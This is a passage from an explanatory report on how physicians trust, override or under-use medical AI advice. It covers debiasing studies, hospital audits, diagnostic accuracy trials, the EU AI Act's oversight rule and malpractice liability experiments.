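Martínez and colleagues repeated the training with 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools, using a metal ring instead of the ferrite. By the end of the demonstration, 90% of the trained group thought the ring worked at least a little. The comparison group attended a workshop on astronomy and space travel. When 75% of patients recovered with or without a drug, trained pupils rated the drug about half a standard deviation lower than the comparison group did (d = 0.48). They did not rate a working drug significantly lower. Six months later, trained pupils still showed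 a weaker illusion than untrained classmates in a new task about mutating aliens.

Training can also produce too much doubt. Barberia, Tubau and colleagues (2018), in *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, let undergraduates experience some biases and then taught them about biases. This reduced their belief in a useless drug, but the study did not include a drug that worked. Martínez, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues (2023), in *A debiasing intervention to reduce the causality bias in undergraduates*, tested 234 trainee teachers and also included a drug that worked. The full training reduced belief in the useless drug but also made trainees underrate the working one by about 0.8 standard deviations. Trainees who received only the explanations, without first falling for the biases, also believed less in the useless drug and still judged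 the working drug accurately.

None of the training studies that Martínez and colleagues list in their 2024 article involved physicians or AI advice. The effect of the AI course in the Pakistan trial is unknown.

Part of the pupils' method would also be hard to use in a hospital, because a doctor cannot withhold an established treatment from half the ward to learn more. Trained pupils gave the useless drug to 53% of patients, compared with 66% for other pupils, and so saw more patients recover without it. A statistical analysis linked about 30% of the training's effect on ratings to giving the drug less often. The rest may come from paying more attention to untreated patients, which a doctor can do without changing anyone's care.

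### Showing physicians the recovery rates

Software could keep the counts that physicians had to remember in the July 2026 task. After each patient, it could show the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients for each of the two labels. Vinas and colleagues did not test this display or the other two remedies below.

The display would probably have helped with the useless drug by showing that about 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The software should also show the difference between the two rates, because people can know both and still not subtract one from the other. For the labels, it would need to show a margin of error. Otherwise a physician might mistake a chance difference between the two groups for proof that the AI was right, or reject a good label because of a few unlucky patients.

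In real care, the same display could make a good drug look harmful. Suppose a drug raises recovery from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors see 100 patients of each kind and treat 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones. Half of the treated patients recover, compared with 70% of the untreated, because most of the untreated had mild cases. A clinician who trusted these figures would reject a drug that helps both groups, and might overrule an AI that correctly recommended it. To prevent this, the software would have to compare patients of similar severity, which requires good records of how ill they were at the start.

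### Stating whether anyone has tested the AI

A hospital could also tell physicians whether an AI is validated or still experimental, as Vinas and colleagues suggest. The closest evidence comes from two studies. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, stating a 20% error rate reduced errors. In the nudge trial, a statement of accuracy was one of the nudge's two parts. Neither study tested the words "validated" and "experimental".

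Labeling the AI "experimental" could reduce a physician's trust in its classification much more than the recoveries themselves would. By the earlier calculation, a physician who began 90% sure of the classification should still have been 87% sure after 60 patients. If the label lowered the starting figure to 50%, the same patients would reduce it only to about 43%. But a physician with no other information would discount a good experimental system as much as a bad one.

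A system can pass its tests at one hospital and fail at another with different patients, and doctors who had been told it was "validated" would then be less likely to notice. It would be more useful to tell them who tested the system, on which patients, when, and how often it was wrong.

### Checking outcomes across a hospital

A hospital that pools its physicians' records can find AI errors that no single physician has enough patients to detect. An average physician in Experiment 2 could measure the difference in the drug's effect between the two labels only to within 52 percentage points. This margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. If 14 such physicians pooled their records, covering 840 patients, they would have about an 80% chance of ruling out the 20-point difference that the physicians reported on average. Together, the 118 physicians in Experiment 2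 treated or observed 7,080 fictitious patients, enough to measure the difference to within about 5 points and provide strong evidence against the labels.

Regular audits would also mean that clinicians didn't have to distrust every piece of advice, because they could rely on a system while it passed and stop using it if it failed. But an audit can also fail a sound system. If a hospital tests a sound system on new patients every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The hospital could reduce that chance by requiring stronger evidence of a fault, but it would then take longer to notice a real one.

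Pooling cases reduces the influence of luck, but a label can still seem correct because it changed the patient's treatment, so the hospital would also need a trial or a holdout set. It would also have to check groups of patients separately, because a system that works well on average can fail for a minority. An audit finds patterns of error only after they have affected many patients, so clinicians still have to catch individual errors about the patients they are treating.

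## Whether deferring to AI helps or harms patients on balance

The physicians in the July 2026 study had nothing to gain by trusting the AI, because its labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. Many of the trials with planted errors are also a poor guide to whether deference helps or harms on balance, because their AI was wrong in about half the cases. A medical AI in ordinary use should be right much more often, so deferring to it would bring the benefits of its correct answers as well as the harms of its mistakes.

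### An AI that was right 95% of the time

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) counted both the helpful and harmful effects of deferring to AI at a hospital in Seoul. Thirteen ear specialists and trainees looked at 100 photographs of eardrums and decided whether each showed a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with the AI's answer but without reasons or a confidence score. On its own, the AI was right about 95 of the 100.

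| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% | 64.1% |
| Correct with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Accepted the AI's answer after first disagreeing | 50 of 76 | 157 of 187 | 188 of 236 | 395 of 499 |
| Correct after accepting | 48 of 50 | 152 of 157 | 179 of 188 | 379 of 395 |
| Correct after rejecting | 11 of 26 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 48 | 33 of 104 |

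The 13 clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses in each session, and their first answer differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these and were then right 95.9% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right 31.7% of the time. Across all the cases, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong.

The AI probably caused few of those 46 new errors. In 33 of them, the clinician and the AI had originally agreed on the correct answer, but the clinician chose a different one three months later. Yi and colleagues attribute this to people judging the same picture differently on different days. Wrong advice therefore led clinicians to abandon at most 13 correct diagnoses.

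The published counts show that the AI's advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 28 percentage points on the 95 photographs it got right and lowered it by 12 points on the five it got wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the AI would have to be wrong about 70% of the time before its advice did more harm than good. The lay people in the skin-cancer experiment by Xu and colleagues gained less from right answers and lost more from wrong ones, but even for them the break-even error rate was between 30% and 46%.

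The 70% figure is very rough, because the 12-point loss comes from only five photographs. The clinicians also did the AI-assisted session second, so some of their improvement may have come from practice or memory. The test also favoured the AI. The AI had learned from photographs from the same hospital, and Yi and colleagues used only pictures that two experts had agreed on, which may have removed the hardest cases. Clinicians typically spent about three seconds on each picture and could not examine the patient.

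### When overriding the AI pays

If a physician and an AI agree, it makes no difference whose answer the patient gets. Only the disagreements matter, so a physician who always overrides the AI changes the share of correct diagnoses by

share of cases with a disagreement × (physician's accuracy in those cases − AI's accuracy in those cases)

Overriding the AI improves accuracy only if the physician is right more often than the AI when they disagree. Judging by the counts in the ear study, the AI was right in about 89% of the disagreements and the clinicians' first answers in about 9%. In the rest, both were wrong. The clinicians disagreed with the AI in 38% of all cases, so always overriding it would have lowered accuracy by about 31 percentage points, from the AI's 95% to the clinicians' 64%.

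But a physician who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve on its results by overriding it in the right cases. The physician may have information the AI lacks, for instance that a patient has stopped taking a medicine still listed in the record. The rule then applies only to the cases the physician overrides, not to all disagreements.

The clinicians in Seoul had some sense of when to doubt the AI. They were right in 32% of the cases where they rejected its answer, compared with 9% across all disagreements. But they would have been right more often if they had accepted its answer in all 104 cases they rejected, because the AI was right in 64 to 69 of them and the clinicians in 33. Junior residents accounted for most of this gap. They were right in only 8 of their 48 rejections, while the AI was right in more than 30. When professors and senior residents rejected the AI's answer,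 they were right roughly as often as it was.

The rule treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in medicine they seldom are. Missing a cancer is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. If an AI detects no sign of cancer and the physician is unsure, ordering the scan may be sensible even though the AI is more likely to be right.

### Physicians who give AI too little weight

The clinicians in the ear study still made 129 wrong diagnoses with the AI's help. In about 100 of these, the AI had shown them the right answer. Under-reliance therefore caused more errors here than over-reliance, the problem in the July 2026 study.

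A Danish study, *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), found that family doctors relied too little on AI. It surveyed 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. The physicians read vignettes of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection and estimated each patient's chance of having one. They then saw a positive or negative result and estimated again. For some physicians, the result came from a dipstick, a strip that changes colour in urine. For the others, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history and the dipstick result.

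The researchers set both tests to detect 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of uninfected patients. A positive result is therefore twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (0.8 ÷ 0.4), so under Bayes' rule it should raise a physician's estimate of the chance of infection from 50% to 67%. A negative result is a third as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (0.2 ÷ 0.6), so it should lower a 50% estimate to 25%.

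On average, the physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result but by only about 11 after an AI result. Around a third of those with the AI largely ignored it, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. The physicians who largely ignored the AI tended to work in clinics that used less technology, but their prescribing was otherwise similar to their colleagues'. Many physicians said they did not understand how the tool turned data into a prediction.

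Some of this caution may have been reasonable. The vignettes already included the patient's age, other illnesses and current prescriptions, and the AI drew on some of the same facts. A physician who had taken those facts into account should have learned less from the AI than from a separate urine test. Huang and colleagues argue that the medical history mostly adds information that physicians would not have readily available. But the overlap cannot easily explain why physicians gave enough weight to positive AI results and too little to negative ones. As a result, they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

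In another part of the experiment, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some read that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick result added little or no new information. They still changed their estimates almost as much as physicians who believed the two results were independent. The same physicians could therefore give too little weight to an AI result on its own and count some of its evidence twice when they also saw the dipstick result.

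Physicians also seem to make poor use of chatbots that perform well alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial with written cases in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. According to the medical reference service epocrates, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using it. A later trial found a modest benefit when physicians received patient information in stages.

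### What simulated cases can show

Newer systems have widened the gap between AI and physicians working alone. Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system was right in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

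*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the system, explains how the hard cases work. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies only the findings requested. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the model invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model grades the final diagnosis.

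MAI-DxO uses a single language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one keeps costs down, and one checks the panel's work for consistency.

This is a better test of diagnostic skill than a vignette that supplies every relevant fact upfront, because choosing what to ask is a large part of a doctor's work. But the information still arrives as text, so nobody has to notice that a patient looks ill or is leaving something out. The journal's cases all have a known and usually difficult answer, so the scores don't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in people with nothing serious. Microsoft also compared its system with individual physicians, while a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases this hard.

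An earlier study in *Science* used the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at several points between a patient's arrival and admission. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the study in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, but objected to the press release's claim about emergency room decisions because the model had given a second opinion on the diagnosis and had not managed patients in real time.

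Both studies compare an AI alone with physicians alone. MAI-DxO's lead means that physicians who always overrode it would do much worse on these cases. We can't tell from this lead whether they could improve on it by overriding it selectively, because physicians may have been right in nearly all of the 17% of hard cases it got wrong, or in none. Microsoft now plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently.

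### The case for removing the physician

In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that physicians who check an AI's work may make care worse. Their opinion article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, challenges the common view that doctors assisted by AI will provide the best care. They write that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a medical history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease.

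Their main claim is that once an AI consistently outperforms people, it also outperforms people working with it, because people override too many of its correct answers. They expect the AI's lead to grow as the models improve and as physicians who rely on them lose skill. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), they think autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical work by 2030, and perhaps for much of it.

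The ear study fits this claim. Clinicians were right 90% of the time with the AI and 64% without it, while the AI alone was right 95% of the time. None of the three groups beat the AI at the main classification.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, also supports it. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. According to epocrates, working together helped when people were better than the model and did harm when the model was better. Vinas and colleagues cite the meta-analysis in connection with synergy, meaning that people and AI together outperform either alone, although it found no synergy on average.

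That average does not mean that using an AI makes doctors worse. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI for its physicians should compare physicians who have the AI with those who don't, and in the ear study the AI helped a great deal. The comparison with the AI alone matters only if the hospital is willing to let the AI decide.

Two of the article's four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who has invested in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, as the newsletter Fitt Insider points out. These interests are a reason to check how the authors chose their evidence, though they do not make the argument wrong.

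Doctors also have a stake in keeping their role. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied to the article by asking, "is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said they should have the final say over AI-assisted recommendations. The survey does not show whether patients do better when physicians have the final say.

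In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution for a different reason, drawing on medicine's long experience of trying to improve care. Researchers traditionally judge care by its structure, process and outcomes. The simulated cases and the ear study measure only whether the diagnosis was right, which is one part of the process. They don't show whether patients lived longer or felt better.

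### Errors that a high average can hide

The strongest reason to keep physicians involved is that an AI's overall accuracy may not hold for a particular patient. Suppose an AI diagnoses 1,000 patients with 95% accuracy, and 20 of its 50 mistakes are among 50 patients from a group that was rare in its training data. A physician who is right 80% of the time with every kind of patient would make 200 mistakes if they overrode the AI for everyone, but only 10 of those would be in that group. If the physician overrode the AI for that group alone, the total would fall from 50 mistakes to 40.

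The physician would first have to know which group the AI classified less accurately. Yi and colleagues could not have checked the AI's accuracy by age or sex, because the hospital had removed those details from the photographs. A physician might also see too few patients from the group to notice the problem.

A hospital might also use an AI on patients unlike those in its training data, or keep using it after diseases and treatments have changed. The AI in Seoul was trained on photographs taken at one hospital between 2018 and 2020, and it might do worse at a hospital with different endoscopes. By the rule for overriding, the professors would do better by ignoring it completely only if its accuracy fell below 79%, and the junior residents only if it fell below 54%. Experienced physicians therefore offer more protection against a failing AI than beginners do, but even professors should accept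 a fairly large drop in accuracy before abandoning it.

A fault in a popular AI can affect patients at every hospital that uses it, whereas one physician's blind spot affects that physician's patients. A physician who makes different mistakes from the AI could catch some of the AI's errors, but only by forming an independent opinion rather than approving every answer.

A hospital can get that independent opinion without letting physicians override a more accurate AI. It could ask physicians to diagnose a random sample of patients before seeing the AI's answer, then have a panel of specialists review the cases where the two disagree. If the panel began siding with physicians more often for one group of patients, or at one clinic, the hospital would know where to let them overrule the AI.

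## Physicians' use of AI and their duty to check it

Most American physicians now use AI at work, but mainly for paperwork and reading. The July 2026 study modelled something else, the choice of a treatment for a patient whom an AI has classified. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's biggest physicians' group, surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives the share who had brought each of these uses into their practice:

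| Use of AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Of the respondents, 72% named at least one use, 19% named none, and 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The survey's headline figure of 81% adds the unsure to the users, and the report labels it "awareness or use". The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, instead says that 81% "use AI in their practices". The 72% is still nearly double the 2023 figure of 38%, but the AMA has since lengthened its list of uses and added an option for being unsure.

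### How close this comes to the experiment

The report does not list choosing a treatment as a separate use. The nearest category is software that predicts health risks, gaps in care and treatment outcomes, which is roughly what the AI in the experiments was supposed to do. This category is not among the seven uses in the table. Of the physicians who thought such software relevant to their practice, 41% already used it or expected to by the end of 2026.

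Literature searches can still affect treatment, since a wrong summary of the standard of care could lead a physician to prescribe the wrong drug. The company behind OpenEvidence, an AI tool that draws on medical journals, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). But a doctor can compare a summary with the research it cites, whereas the physicians in the experiments could check a label only against their patients' recoveries. *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* obscured this difference by introducing the July study with the AMA's figures and describing doctors as using AI for "determining" standards of care.

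The AMA relied on what physicians reported and did not check it against the software their hospitals had installed. Some physicians may follow a risk score without knowing that an AI produced it. The results also don't show how often physicians accept an AI's answer or catch a wrong one.

The survey provides some evidence on Vinas's worry that people are using AI without training. About 27% of the physicians had received no AI training from any source. Among the rest, only 11% said they had received "a lot".

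### The European rule on human oversight

Vinas and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as a reason to expect that humans will correct an AI's mistakes. In their summary, AI systems in high-risk areas such as healthcare cannot operate autonomously, and people must oversee the output, "validating or rejecting" it. The rule is in Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces with the latest amendments. It requires the companies that provide high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

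- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

The paper is right that the Act requires human oversight and a power to reject the AI's output. But Article 14 does not ban autonomous operation. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, context and "level of autonomy". It requires people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, with some exceptions.

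The Act also treats only some healthcare AI as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI system qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an outside assessment under EU product law. Most AI medical devices meet that test, including software for diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support. A program that sorted patients by their sensitivity to a drug would probably qualify too, but one that only drafts visit notes probably would not.

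Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Article 14 requires the provider to make awareness of it possible, but does not oblige physicians to overcome it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement would be hard to enforce. Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments suggest that awareness may not be enough to overcome the bias.

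The physicians in the July study could override any label, as Article 14 describes. They also saw whether each patient recovered, which Vinas and colleagues describe as useful feedback for learning that the labels were wrong. But nobody had told them how accurate the AI was or where it tended to fail, so they lacked the understanding of the system that Article 14 calls for. In that respect, the experiments tested oversight under worse conditions than the law sets out.

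Article 14 does not apply to any medical AI yet. The EU adopted a law postponing it on 8 July 2026, the day before the study came out. The law firm Cooley notes that this amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, there are now two starting dates:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, among them emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
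| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, among them medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Under the original timetable, every rule in the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay partly to technical standards that were not ready. It also lets the Commission limit particular requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection, so the oversight rule for medical devices could still change. Organisations that provide or use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it well enough, but must take measures to support that understanding.

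### Who is responsible in the United States

American policy puts the duty on the physician more directly. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes an April 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors. Under the policy, physicians are "ultimately responsible" for their use of AI and should be "held accountable for any harms that occur". The Federation accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still expects them to justify the decision. The policy guides the state boards but is not itself a law.

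Ashoo, a physician, doubts that doctors can meet this standard. They can easily check that a source exists and contains the claim an AI attributes to it. It takes much longer to judge whether the AI has accounted for the study's limits, and longer still to judge whether several findings together support the AI's advice for a particular patient. A doctor who does all this has done most of the work the AI was meant to save. Ashoo cites a September 2026 experiment with simulated cases in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

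The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, and much of the AI in hospitals does not. In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the agency warned about automation bias, especially when clinicians have to act quickly. It revised that guidance in January 2026. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is now considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach and avoid burdensome monitoring of products already on the market.

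The AMA is trying to shift some of the responsibility away from physicians. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that an issue brief the AMA published in early November 2026 assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. The following week, the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data, and hospitals to be responsible for harmful errors by tools they require physicians to use.

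In one of its examples, which resembles the July experiments, an AI gives plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check that information. The argument for a shield is strong in such a case but weaker when the doctor could have checked and did not. It is also awkward for a profession in which almost everyone wants the final say over AI recommendations. Bettelheim describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death, involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

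### When a physician overrules the AI and is wrong

On 23 November 2026, Axios reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) that physicians who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. The report draws mainly on an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues. *NEJM AI* had published the experiment 18 months earlier, on 22 May 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

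The researchers asked more than 1,300 lay people to act as jurors, as described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one invented case a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest and the patient died. Participants read one of five versions, chosen at random. One version did not mention AI. In the others an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. For the brain bleed, these shares sided with the patient:

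| What the jurors read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate stated | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the chest case, 79% of jurors sided against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. Bettelheim adds that fewer did so when they knew the AI's error rate.

The 17-point rise from 56% to 73% is too large to attribute to chance, but the fall from 56% to 50% could be due to chance. The AI's agreement may therefore have given the radiologist no protection unless jurors also knew how often the AI missed such cases.

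The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable. If a good AI flags a possible bleed, the radiologist has more reason to look again, and missing the bleed is a worse mistake. But a flag from a system that raises many false alarms gives much less reason to look again, and jurors who don't know the error rate can't tell which kind of system the radiologist used.

### When the AI recommends a treatment

The radiology cases are about diagnosis, and none involves an AI that was wrong and a doctor who was right. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the July study. It describes a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment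 harmed the patient in every version.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The sample included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American courts generally leave the question to a jury.

| Average rating | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
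| Accepted standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The article prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, but its other figures show that 6.07 is meant.)

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was nonstandard, accepting or rejecting it made little difference to their judgments. The US results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which tested 2,000 American adults.

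The German physicians' ratings only weakly support Tacconelli and colleagues' claim that the ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were equivalent. Within the 95% margin, these physicians could have preferred accepting by up to 0.75 points, as large as the gap for standard advice. Still, every average in the table is above the midpoint of 4, so even the least popular decision seemed fairly reasonable to most groups.

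The drug in the July study was still in development, so there was no standard treatment to depart from. If these results apply to that situation, a jury would have judged a physician about the same for following the AI's label as for ignoring it.

### Catching errors without being blamed

Physicians therefore face a conflict. Medical boards expect them to catch an AI's errors, and the European rule will require AI systems to let physicians override them. But a physician who overrides the AI and is wrong looks worse to a jury than one who made the same mistake without AI. A correct override prevents the harm, so it goes unnoticed and leads to no lawsuit.

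The pressure to agree with the AI is stronger when it raises an alarm. A radiologist who suspects a bleed that the AI missed can order another scan at little legal risk, but one who dismisses an alarm may be sued if the bleed is real. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 alarms, of which five are real, and all five patients sue. At the rates in the brain-bleed case, the radiologist would lose between three and four of the lawsuits, compared with about three without AI. Ordering a scan after every alarm would find all five bleeds and avoid the lawsuits, but 95 patients would have a scan they did not need. Bernstein calls this "defensive medicine" and worries about its cost and the anxiety it causes patients.

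Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result, as well as after, can reduce the blame a radiologist receives for a missed diagnosis. In a follow-up experiment published in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about the same missed bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The second reading takes time, and in this story it did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times.

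Mock jurors read a short account and give an answer, without hearing competing experts or deliberating as real jurors do. Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury. The experiments also start with a patient who has already been harmed, so they don't measure how often each decision causes harm, which matters just as much to a doctor's overall risk.

None of these studies observed physicians treating patients, so it is unclear whether fear of a lawsuit makes them defer to AI. In the AMA's survey, 31% chose clear liability rules as the regulatory step that would most increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. This shows that liability concerns them, but a doctor worried about being sued might follow the AI more closely, check it more carefully or avoid using it. The physicians in the July study followed the labels even though the patients were invented and nobody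 could sue over them.
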